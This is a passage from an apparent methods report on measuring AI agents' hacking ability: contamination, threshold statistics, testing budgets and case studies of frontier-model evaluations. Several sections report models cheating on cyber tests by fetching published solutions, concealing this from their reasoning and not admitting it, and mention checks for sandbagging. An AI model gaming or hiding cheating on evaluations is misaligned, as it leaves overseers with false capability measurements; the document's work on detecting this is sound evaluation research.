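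A more basic objection is that the change may make the task harder. Names and descriptions often contain hints, so rewriting them can remove information that an honest solver would use. Changes to the code can matter much more, as Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, found when they altered 2 Cybench and 14 InterCode challenges. An automatic check confirmed that the original solution still worked on every copy. They ran 13 model configurations five times on each version, for 1,040 attempts per type of change:

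| Change to the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
| Several kinds of irrelevant code and comments | 64.0% |
| Both of the above | 55.7% |
| Heavy scrambling by a separate program | 28.4% |

The drop from 98% to 64% alone doesn't show contamination, because the altered tasks took more work and the token budget stayed the same. Agents made about twice as many tool calls on the copies with irrelevant code, and 97.9% of failures across the whole experiment happened because the agent reached its token limit. The small effect of renaming is good evidence that these agents didn't depend on familiar names, but they could still have remembered the solution method, which works just as well after the names change.

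Researchers can separate difficulty from memory by giving the original and altered tasks to a model that couldn't have seen the originals. If its score drops as much as the tested models' scores, the altered tasks are probably just harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results for two models on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that both may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. Without an unexposed model for comparison, it is unclear how much of each drop comes from overfitting and how much from extra difficulty. The 2.5-point difference between the drops is small enough to be noise.

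Testers can avoid much of this problem by changing a challenge's answer instead of its difficulty. They can copy the challenge and give it a new flag in the same format. An agent that solves the copy will find the new flag. If an agent submits the old flag instead, it has relied on memory, so a single case is again informative.

### Looking up solutions during a test

An agent with internet access can find a published solution even if its training data contained nothing about the task. Hamin and Edelman's 2025 CAISI report, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, classifies this as solution contamination, which also includes answers exposed by a faulty test environment. Unlike in training contamination, the agent gets the answer during the run. Tasks newer than the model's cutoff are therefore not safe once somebody publishes a solution, and comparing older and newer tasks can miss the problem.

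Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that whether an agent looks up answers depends on the run. The builders of a benchmark can't guarantee that future agents won't look up its answers, so whoever reports a score has to check the runs behind it. That usually means reading transcripts, the records of everything an agent wrote and did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that pass-or-fail scores can't replace transcripts, because a copied answer gets the same mark as one the agent worked out itself.

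CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a search for cheating in more transcripts than people could read. Language models scored the transcripts against a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, and people then checked the successful cases. On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a published solution to solve a task and one in which o3 had. It found none for the other models it examined.

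Hamin and Edelman estimate the total at 0.3% of Cybench transcripts, which they call a lower bound because the review may have missed some cases. An average over all models can also hide a larger effect on one of them. If GPT-5 had run each task once, three copied solutions would have added 7.5 points to its score. The effect would be smaller with more runs per task, but CAISI doesn't give the number of runs per task for each model.

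Agents look up solutions much more often when searching is easy. Lee and colleagues, who ran the live-contest study, added web search to an agent and report that its success rate on the older NYU challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. These rates match 68 and 130 successes in 540 combinations of model and challenge, a gain of 62. The transcripts contained 71 cheating attempts, so copying could explain most of the gain. Some of the gain may still be legitimate, since human players also search for techniques during competitions.

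Transcripts can show whether an agent remembered a flag or looked it up, at least in clear cases. Milner and colleagues ran six models on 240 challenges, including Cybench's, and checked whether the agent had carried out an attack before it obtained each flag. It had done so in 72.9% of the 1,056 recoveries. In another 10.9%, human reviewers agreed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% showed no evidence of either. In most of these, 151 cases, the task itself had exposed the flag. Only 17 involved memory or lookup, nine of them memory.

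Nine recalled flags in 1,056 is less than 1%, but this is a lower bound on the influence of training data. If an agent remembered the method from a published solution and then carried out the attack, the result would count as a genuine success, and the transcript would look much like that of an agent that had found the method itself.

Cheating can also be hard to detect. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked tried to cheat on cyber tasks at least some of the time. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore combines automatic monitoring with manual review, and treats the rates it detects as lower bounds.

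### Cheating on 23 Cybench tasks

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed study of cheating on Cybench, *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models web tools and ran them on 23 medium-difficulty tasks under three sets of instructions. The baseline instructions had no rule against cheating, the standard ones prohibited it, and the severe ones listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then audited the 1,518 transcripts.

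At baseline, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. The audit flagged 78 of those passes, and counting them as failures lowers the average score to 26.1%. On five of the 23 tasks, the audit flagged every baseline pass, 40 in total. Counting only those 40 as failures would lower the average to 33.6%.

Flagged passes made up 15% of all baseline attempts, about 50 times CAISI's rate. The models were newer and had dedicated web tools, which probably explains part of the gap. CAISI also counted only tasks that agents had solved by finding a solution, while Kouremetis and colleagues flagged any attempt to find one, even if the search returned nothing useful. Agents may therefore have produced some of the 78 flagged passes by solving the task themselves.

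Subtracting flagged passes also doesn't show how the model would have scored without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 makes this clear:

| How to score Claude Opus 4.8 | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all passes count | 19 of 23 | 83% |
| Baseline, leave out tasks with flagged passes | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Baseline, flagged passes count as failures | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| New runs, standard rule against cheating | 20 of 23 | 87% |
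| New runs, severe rule against cheating | 14 of 23 | 61% |

The audit flagged none of the passes in the last two rows, although it found that under the standard rule the model tried to cheat on two tasks, both of which it failed. Opus evidently could solve many of the tasks on which it had cheated, so 35% badly understates its ability. Excluding those tasks isn't a reliable correction either, because an agent may look for help mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. Across all models, the rate of clean passes rose from 26.1% at baseline to 36.0% under the standard rule and 34.4% under the severe one. Five tasks had no clean passes at baseline, and models later solved three of them cleanly.

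Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so small differences between conditions mean little. Even when the audit found no cheating under either of two conditions, the outcome differed between them 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues warn against interpreting differences of four tasks or fewer for a single model.

Rerunning the affected tasks with access to published solutions blocked is better than adjusting the old score. A rule in the prompt helps, but eight models still had flagged passes under the severe rule. Blocking access works without the agent's cooperation, but it doesn't remove training contamination, so an agent with a clean transcript from an isolated test may still have memorized the solution.

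### From a leak to points on a score

For a fixed set of n tasks, the inflation from leaked tasks is:

Inflation = (1/n) × Σ (success rate with the leak − success rate without it)

A recited flag shows that a task belongs in the sum over leaked tasks, but it doesn't give the success rate the model would have had without the leak. Opus 4.7 recited 2 of 27 picoCTF flags and solved 25 of the 27 challenges in the ordinary test. Those two leaks could have added 7.4 points to its score if it would otherwise have failed both challenges, or nothing if it would have solved them anyway. Leaks that the recall test missed could have added more.

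When a benchmark has leaked almost completely, a model's score without the leak is very uncertain. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that a base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96.3% of the HumanEval programming problems and their reference solutions without any of that text in its input. In one case it reproduced a typing error. The model scored 100% on HumanEval, but only 3.66% when the researchers counted every leaked problem as wrong. The paper describes the lower score as a conservative measure. Without the leak, the model could have scored anywhere from about 4% to 100%.

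*AICrypto* (2025) found that models did no better on 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online than on 65 without them. The paper concludes that contamination hadn't meaningfully inflated the models' performance. But the challenges with official solutions may have been harder, which could have hidden a benefit from contamination, as can also happen in comparisons by publication date.

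*FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark based on published optimization research, tested whether models remembered the papers behind its tasks. It cautions that a positive result doesn't prove that a model used its memory, and that the test can miss contamination. Removing every task that any model seemed to remember left 74 of 180 tasks. The leading models stayed the same, but some in the middle changed places. The same rate of removal would leave about 16 tasks in a 40-task security benchmark, and a score of 50% on 16 tasks has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

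## Can a few dozen tasks show that a capability threshold has been crossed?

A claim about a capability threshold may be that an agent can do something at all, or that its success rate is above or below a certain level. Small benchmarks can establish that an agent can do something, but they are much worse at showing where its success rate lies.

One verified success is enough to show that an agent can do a task. If it takes over a test network once, testers don't need a confidence interval to conclude that it can. They do need to check that the success was real, because agents sometimes get flags from leaks, published solutions or faults in the setup. A single success also gives little idea of how often the agent would succeed again, or whether it could take over a different network.

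### A 50% threshold on 40 tasks

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at a success rate of 50%, and an agent attempts 40 independent tasks once each. An agent whose true rate is 50% has a 7.7% chance of solving 25 or more tasks and a 4.0% chance of solving 26 or more. If the tester accepts at most a 5% risk of wrongly placing such an agent above the threshold, the agent has to solve at least 26 tasks, a score of 65%. This test is one-sided because it checks only whether the rate is above 50%. A two-sided test at the same 5% level would require 27.

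By symmetry, a score of 14 or lower is needed to show that an agent's rate is below 50%. A score from 15 to 25 doesn't establish whether the rate is above or below 50%.

| True success rate | 26 or more solved: above 50% | 15 to 25 solved: no verdict | 14 or fewer solved: below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| 55% | 13% | 86% | 1% |
| 60% | 32% | 68% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 81% | 19% | Almost 0 |
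| 80% | 99% | 1% | Almost 0 |

An agent with a true success rate of 60% is clearly above the threshold, but the test detects this only about a third of the time. A tester who takes any score under 26 to mean that an agent is below the threshold would be wrong about this one roughly two times in three. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would take about 160 tasks.

With 40 independent tasks, the agent's true rate must be about 20 points above the threshold for the test to be reliable. If related tasks had a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example based on Cybench's four competitions, the gap would have to be about 25 points. For the 90%-or-10% agent from earlier sections, running each of the 40 independent tasks ten times would reduce the required gap only from 20 points to about 16. The gap would fall to about 4 points if the threshold concerned only these 40 tasks, but thresholds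 for hacking ability are hardly ever that narrow.

Thresholds near 100% are even harder to test. An agent has to solve all 40 tasks to show that its success rate is above 90%, and an agent with a true rate of 95% does that only 13% of the time. Even a perfect score can't show that the rate is above 95%, because 13% is too high a chance to rule out a true rate of exactly 95%.

### What can zero successes rule out?

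An agent with a success rate of θ fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − θ)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for θ gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, is good when n is more than about ten.

| Failures with no success | Highest compatible success rate |
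|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These are one-sided limits. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at 25% for 13 failures.

Repeated attempts at one task don't count as different tasks. If an agent fails one task 75 times, its chance of solving that task in a single attempt is probably below 3.9%, but it might easily solve a different task.

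Even a low success rate can matter. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. On one of the company's cryptography challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 a run, so each success cost about $224. On a challenge that involved moving through a network, a success rate of 4.16% at $40.18 a run meant about $965 per success. Many attackers could afford either amount. A tester who stopped after ten runs of the cryptography challenge would have had an 84% chance of seeing no successes.

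Irregular recommends stating how much the tester spent on a task that the agent never solved. Under the rule of three, an agent that fails all n runs probably has a success rate below 3/n. If each run costs c, the expected cost per success is therefore probably above nc/3, or a third of the total spent. After $10,000 of failed runs, a tester can conclude that a success would probably cost at least $3,300 on average. After 20 failed runs at $1 each, that lower bound is only about $7.

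When an attacker can't keep retrying, the chance of success within a few attempts matters more than the cost of eventually succeeding. Irregular gives the example of a state-backed group attacking one sensitive system, where a failed attempt could alert the defenders and close off the route.

### Eleven of 12 and none of 13

In November 2025, Google DeepMind used two small sets of challenges to help decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the company's critical capability level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Crossing a lower alert threshold means that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment.

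Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes both sets, which the company developed with an outside partner. The older set has 50 challenges, of which 12 are hard, and each tests a single difficult step such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The 13 newer challenges simulate complete attacks. An agent might have to explore a network, exploit a weakness, map the machines behind it and then exploit another. A challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each.

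| Model and challenges | Solved | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 models, older hard set | 6 of 12 | 21% to 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, older hard set | 11 of 12 | 62% to 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, newer set | 0 of 13 | 0% to 25% |

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had met the alert threshold but not reached the critical level.

If the 12 older challenges were a random sample of similar professional-level problems, Gemini 3 Pro could solve between 62% and 99.8% of such problems, given 75 attempts at each. Under the same assumption, it could solve at most about a quarter of complete attacks like the 13 newer ones. These ranges are only a rough guide, because the developers chose the challenges to cover particular skills and types of attack.

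The 11 successes are good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could do most of these tasks at least once. In two of them, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have solved both challenges in the intended way, and counted them as successes as a precaution. Without them, the score would be 9 of 12, with an interval of 43% to 95%. The report doesn't give the number of solved challenges that triggers the alert, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have reached it without those two.

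The increase from 6 to 11 is less certain than it looks. If Gemini 3 Pro solved every challenge that the Gemini 2.5 models had solved, the results differ on only five challenges, all in its favor, and an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.06. Gemini 3 Pro was also allowed more steps and had extra tools, including web search, and Google warns against comparing the results directly. Google prefers to measure its newest models as well as it can, even if that makes comparisons with older ones less fair, which is the right priority when deciding whether a threshold has been crossed.

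### How much does the zero prove?

The 13 failures support the more important conclusion, that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level. How strongly they support it depends on how many of these challenges a model at that level would solve. If such a model would solve half of them, its chance of solving none is about 1 in 8,000, so the result would be very strong evidence. If it would solve one in five, the chance is 5.5%. If it would solve only one in ten, the chance is 25%, and the result would be weak evidence. Google defines the critical level in terms of harm and doesn't give a success rate on these challenges, so readers can't tell which case applies.

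The bound is also much weaker for any one kind of attack, because the newer challenges cover seven kinds, with about two challenges for each. An agent that could solve more than three quarters of the challenges of one kind might still fail two in a row 5% of the time.

The evidence may be much stronger for the 13 challenges themselves. If Gemini 3 Pro also made 75 attempts at each of them, all 975 attempts failed, so its average success rate on this fixed set is probably below 0.3% per attempt. The upper limit on its success rate for similar challenges is still about a quarter.

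A score of zero for complete attacks can also hide a lot of partial progress, because an agent that gets through every stage but the last scores the same as one that fails immediately. This matters because Google is concerned about how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, and a human attacker could finish what the agent started. Counting completed stages would therefore be a useful addition to the score.

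Failures need as much checking as successes. A model can score zero because of a broken environment, a refusal to help, a small budget or sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly because it recognizes a test. Google sampled transcripts from its tests, looked for 12 kinds of technical failure in its agent evaluations and ran automated checks for sandbagging, which found no sandbagging. These checks make the zero more credible, but it still applies only to the scaffold and budget that Google used, and an attacker with a better scaffold might do better.

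Google considered more than the count. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results, and outside testers also found that the model still struggled with hard tasks. The conclusion seems reasonable given all this evidence, but the 13 failures alone would be weak support for it.

### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind's model cards for later Gemini 3 models give conclusions without challenge counts. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card (2026) reports that the model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. With Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation, the model did considerably worse once the testers accounted for cost, and it showed no sign of higher capability even with a large budget.

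In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) again placed a model above the alert threshold and below the critical level. Its reports on two models released in between, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), rely partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results and partly on additional cyber tests. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the grounds that the newer model had no material increase in the relevant abilities.

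Without the counts, outsiders can't tell how large an increase these comparisons could have missed. If a comparison used only the 13 newer challenges and the older model had solved none, the newer model would have to solve at least six for the difference to be significant in the exact paired test. Waiting for six would be a mistake, because one verified success would show that the newer model could carry out a complete attack of a kind the older one never managed.

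Gemini 3 Pro's zero is also a poor guide to what Google's models can do now. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the company's strongest model of October 2026 as having state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities.

### From 3 in 10 to 6 in 10

AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step attack range, "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

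The success rate appears to have doubled, but this difference alone is compatible with no change. If both versions had the same chance of success, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). A 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60.

The first version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so the newer one would have needed at least 9 successes in 10 for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the test would find a significant difference only 12% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take nearly 50 attempts by each version, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

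Even the comparison with the next best model of the time is uncertain if it relies on completed attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none in ten attempts and Mythos Preview completed three, a difference with a p-value of 0.21. AISI could still correctly report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, because that requires only one success.

The average number of completed steps can be more informative, since it also counts progress in unfinished attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. As calculated earlier, the standard error for Mythos Preview is at least 2.2 steps. If the standard error for Opus was about the same, the 6-step gap is 1.9 times its own standard error. That is just short of statistical significance, but it is better evidence of a real difference than the completion counts.

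The newer version's average step count depends on how far its four unfinished attempts got. If they averaged about 18 steps, like the first version's unfinished attempts, the overall average would be about 26. That would be an increase of 4 steps, only about 1.3 standard errors, and all of it would come from the extra completed attacks. Step counts would strengthen the case for improvement only if the newer version's unfinished attempts had also got further than the first version's.

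The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system and adds some evidence. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first version also had ten attempts, an exact test that combines both ranges gives a p-value of 0.07, or 0.03 if the tester had decided in advance to look only for improvement. The newer version is probably better on these two networks, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

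In the first result on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the stage that would have tested its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that its failure therefore didn't necessarily mean it was bad at such attacks. Chance could also have played a part, since an agent with a 15% chance of completing the range on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 20% of the time.

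### Why don't ten attempts cover other networks?

A range counts as one task however often an agent attempts it. Suppose the agent's chance of success varies between similar networks with a standard deviation of 30 points. One network can then differ from the average by nearly 60 points, so even if a tester knew that the agent's chance on The Last Ones was exactly 60%, the average for all such networks could plausibly be almost anything from 0% to 100%.

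Real networks may also differ from the test in ways that affect every attempt. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The agent also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

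This is a sensible way to report a result from one range. The claim is about what the agent can do and includes the conditions under which AISI observed the success. It still depends on some real networks resembling The Last Ones, which is easy to believe. A result from one range would have given almost no support to a claim that the agent could take over 30% or 60% of such networks.

### Floors and ceilings

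A set of tasks can distinguish between agents only if the agents solve some of the tasks and fail others. The set has a floor effect if the tasks are so hard that every agent scores near zero, and a ceiling effect if they are so easy that every agent scores near 100%. In both cases, large differences in ability produce small differences in score.

The Rasch model described earlier shows how large this loss is. Suppose agent B's log-odds of success are 2 higher than agent A's on every task, which is a big difference in ability. The expected gap between their scores on 40 tasks depends heavily on difficulty:

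| Difficulty of the tasks | Agent A's success rate | Agent B's success rate | Expected gap, out of 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 1.6 |
| Medium | 27% | 73% | 18.5 |
| Hard | 0.7% | 5% | 1.6 |

The difference in ability between the two agents is the same in every row, but only the medium tasks would reliably reveal it. Both agents might solve every easy task and fail every hard one. A set that mixes all three levels works for a wider range of agents, but only a third of its tasks are at the right level for comparing these two. With only a few dozen tasks, covering a wider range of ability therefore means measuring it less precisely.

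Gemini 3 Pro scored close to the ceiling of Google's older hard set and at the floor of its newer one. Its ability was therefore between the level needed for most single steps and the level needed for complete attacks, but those levels may be far apart. A much better model might score 12 instead of 11 on the older set and still score zero on the newer one. A developer who looked only at those two scores would see almost no change.

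Counting a challenge as solved after one success in 75 attempts lowers the older set's ceiling. An agent with a 1% chance per attempt gets credit for a challenge 53% of the time, and one with a 4% chance gets credit 95% of the time. Higher success rates barely raise the score, so a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts scores almost the same as one that never fails, although the second is far more useful to an attacker who has only one chance. Google increased the number of attempts for newer models to get more information about challenges with a low chance of success, and it works well for those. If Google also published the number of successful attempts at each challenge, readers could see how reliable the model is on the rest.

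Models improve so quickly that a task set doesn't stay informative for long. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time a year later. AISI also expects ranges without defenses to stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and plans to build ranges with active monitoring and incident response.

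Ceilings also affect forecasts. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, but The Decoder reports that they had saturated the test suite, so the estimates for them were very uncertain. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks in a set, its limit is probably beyond those tasks, but testers need harder ones to find out how far.

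## How should a fixed testing budget be spent?

A tester with money left over can build another task or run the existing ones again. Suppose a task costs c_task to build, each run costs c_run, and the budget B has to cover n tasks with T runs each:

B = n × (c_task + T × c_run)

Solving this for n and inserting it into the earlier formula for the variance of generalized accuracy gives:

Var(mean score) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/T) × (c_task + T × c_run) / B

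Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on T. The term σ_b² × c_run × T grows with the number of runs, because money spent on repetition can't buy new tasks. The term σ_w² × c_task / T shrinks, because repetition averages out luck. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

T* = √( (c_task / c_run) × (σ_w² / σ_b²) )

The agent in earlier examples has a within-task variance of 0.09 and a between-task variance of 0.16. If a new task costs as much as 100 runs, T* is √(100 × 0.09/0.16) = 7.5, so the tester should run each task seven or eight times. The table shows what a budget worth 4,320 runs would buy:

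| Runs per task | Tasks the budget covers | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 7.7 points |
| 3 | 41 | 6.8 points |
| 8 | 40 | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 36 | 6.8 points |
| 50 | 28 | 7.6 points |

Anything from three to 20 runs is nearly as good as the optimum, so a rough guess at the costs is enough.

The best number of runs also depends on what the tester wants to know. To compare two agents on the same tasks, the tester replaces σ_b² with ω², the variance across tasks of the true gap between the agents. With the earlier value of ω = 0.25, the optimum rises to 12 runs per task for each agent. If the tester instead wants a score for each of ten agents, the cost of building the tasks is spread across all ten, and the optimum falls from 7.5 runs to between two and three.

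If suitable tasks already exist and cost nothing, the formula favors running as many tasks as possible once each. This may soon apply to some security tests. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, had AI agents write 353 tasks in which a coding agent must find and repair planted vulnerabilities. Model fees were about 64 cents per task, compared with 79 cents per test run (a budget of $5,000 for 6,354 runs). But the 64 cents doesn't include expert review, and precise results on synthetic programs may not carry over to real ones.

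### Finding out how noisy the agent is

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same formula and apply it to 16 models on 99 programming problems. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, the five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of problems, and the within-task variance was 0.28 times the between-task variance. At that ratio, a second run per problem is worthwhile only when adding a problem costs several times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The models wrote each program in a single response at a low temperature, so agents' results may well vary more between runs.

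A pilot with two or three runs per task is enough to roughly estimate both variances. Zhou and colleagues consider estimating these variances the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise reserves part of a fixed budget for repeated runs, and considers designs that skip some tasks.

After the pilot, a tester who cares only about fixed-set accuracy can give more runs to the tasks with the most variable outcomes. Suppose an agent always solves ten tasks, never solves another ten, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 20. Dividing 400 runs equally among the 40 tasks gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Running only the 20 uncertain tasks, 20 times each, reduces it to 1.3 points.

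The tester doesn't know in advance which tasks have the most variable results, and a short pilot can mislead. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task gets the same result in two runs 82% of the time, so a two-run pilot would usually show no variation. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes a two-stage method that avoids bias by fixing the weight of the pilot results before testing starts.

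### When more tasks don't help

*Agent Evaluation Reliability: More tasks won't (always) fix an agent leaderboard*, by Michael Hardy and colleagues, examines 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index. None of them is a security benchmark.

The analysis uses generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that splits the variation in scores into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. The tester decides which parts are signal for a particular claim and which are noise. Reliability is then the signal's share of the total:

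Reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

A reliability of 1 means that another test of the same kind would rank the agents identically, and 0 means that the ranking is pure noise. Reliability depends on which agents are ranked. A test with a standard error of 5 points has a reliability of 0.96 if the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, but only 0.5 if the agents are similar and the standard deviation is 5 points.

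To rank models regardless of scaffold, Hardy and colleagues use this formula for n tasks and s scaffolds:

Reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MI²/n + σ_MS²/s + σ_e²/(ns))

Here σ_M² is the variance between models. The term σ_MI² arises because models are good at different tasks, and σ_MS² because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. The remaining variance is σ_e². Adding tasks shrinks every noise term except σ_MS²/s, which only more scaffolds can reduce. If one model does well with the scaffold the tester chose, testing on a thousand more tasks will measure that advantage more precisely but won't show whether the model would keep it with another scaffold.

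The following are results for five of the nine leaderboard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking fixed systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
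| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed systems (a particular model with a particular scaffold) but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Online-Mind2Web has the second-most tasks but ranks models least reliably, while CORE-Bench Hard ranks them most reliably with only 45 tasks.

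Some of the figures for models are very rough. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models ran with both scaffolds, so the data provide little evidence of how scaffolds change the ranking, and the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

These results are compatible with the earlier advice to add tasks. That advice was for estimating how one agent, including its scaffold, would score on similar tasks, and all the sampling error in that estimate shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The ceiling applies to claims about a model across scaffolds.

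Tasks matter even more for a claim about a threshold. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every agent's score, which doesn't change the ranking but can push an agent over the threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were consistently less reliable than rankings and concluded that the nine benchmarks can't support reliable absolute scores.

The average over scaffolds may also be the wrong target for a decision about misuse, because an attacker will look for the scaffold that works best. In that case, the tester should try several scaffolds and retest the strongest with fresh runs.

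### How much do scaffolds matter?

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found a smaller role for scaffolds on two coding benchmarks. Its SWE-bench Verified data came from 166 public submissions, but 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold. Among the 35 submissions in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings for 5%. With ten models and ten scaffolds, the interval for the scaffold share is 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

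Bulut's results seem to differ from those of Hardy and colleagues mostly because of the models compared. In both studies, the effect of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold has a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log-odds, enough to move a success rate from 50% to about 65%. But models varied more than twice as much in Bulut's overlapping submissions as they did on a typical benchmark in Hardy's study, so scaffold effects of the same size changed their ranking less. When two leading models have similar ability, scaffolds therefore matter more to the comparison than Bulut's percentages suggest.

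Evidence from security tests is limited. When Zhang and colleagues tried a pseudoterminal on Cybench, GPT-4o solved three fewer tasks in the best of three attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more. In SecProbe, the three best models' pass rates differed by only 0.9 to 1.4 points between two scaffolds.

*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project by Ho, applied generalizability theory to four models in two simulated systems and obtained a reliability of 0.871 for a score of whether agents avoided harm during a test. Two models that reported only 3 of 42 known weaknesses between them got the best safety scores, presumably because they did so little. A ranking can therefore be reliable without measuring what matters, so Ho reports the weaknesses found as a separate score. Ho also warns against treating the results as a leaderboard, since 22% of the variance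 came from models doing relatively better in one system than in the other.

### Pooling benchmarks

A fixed number of tasks can also come from one benchmark or from several. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running every task cost over $47,000, but running about 14 from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. Small samples are less dependable for identifying the top model. In repeated draws of 15 tasks per benchmark, the top model matched the full results 83% of the time.

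This gain applies to claims about agents' general ability, where a model's particular strengths on one benchmark are noise that pooling averages out. If the claim is about hacking, a model's particular strength at hacking is part of the signal, and adding airline-booking and spreadsheet tasks would dilute it.

Pooling security benchmarks from different sources is much more useful because the result depends less on a few groups of related tasks. But the pooled tasks must still test the ability that the claim is about. Adding short puzzles to a set of attack ranges won't show whether an agent can take over a network.

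### Adaptive testing

Most agents find some tasks trivial and others hopeless, so many runs provide little information about their ability. Under the Rasch model, a run on a task the agent has a 50% chance of solving gives about five times as much information as a run on one it has a 95% chance of solving. In adaptive testing, the tester updates the estimate of the agent's ability after each result, then picks the unused task whose chance of success is closest to 50%.

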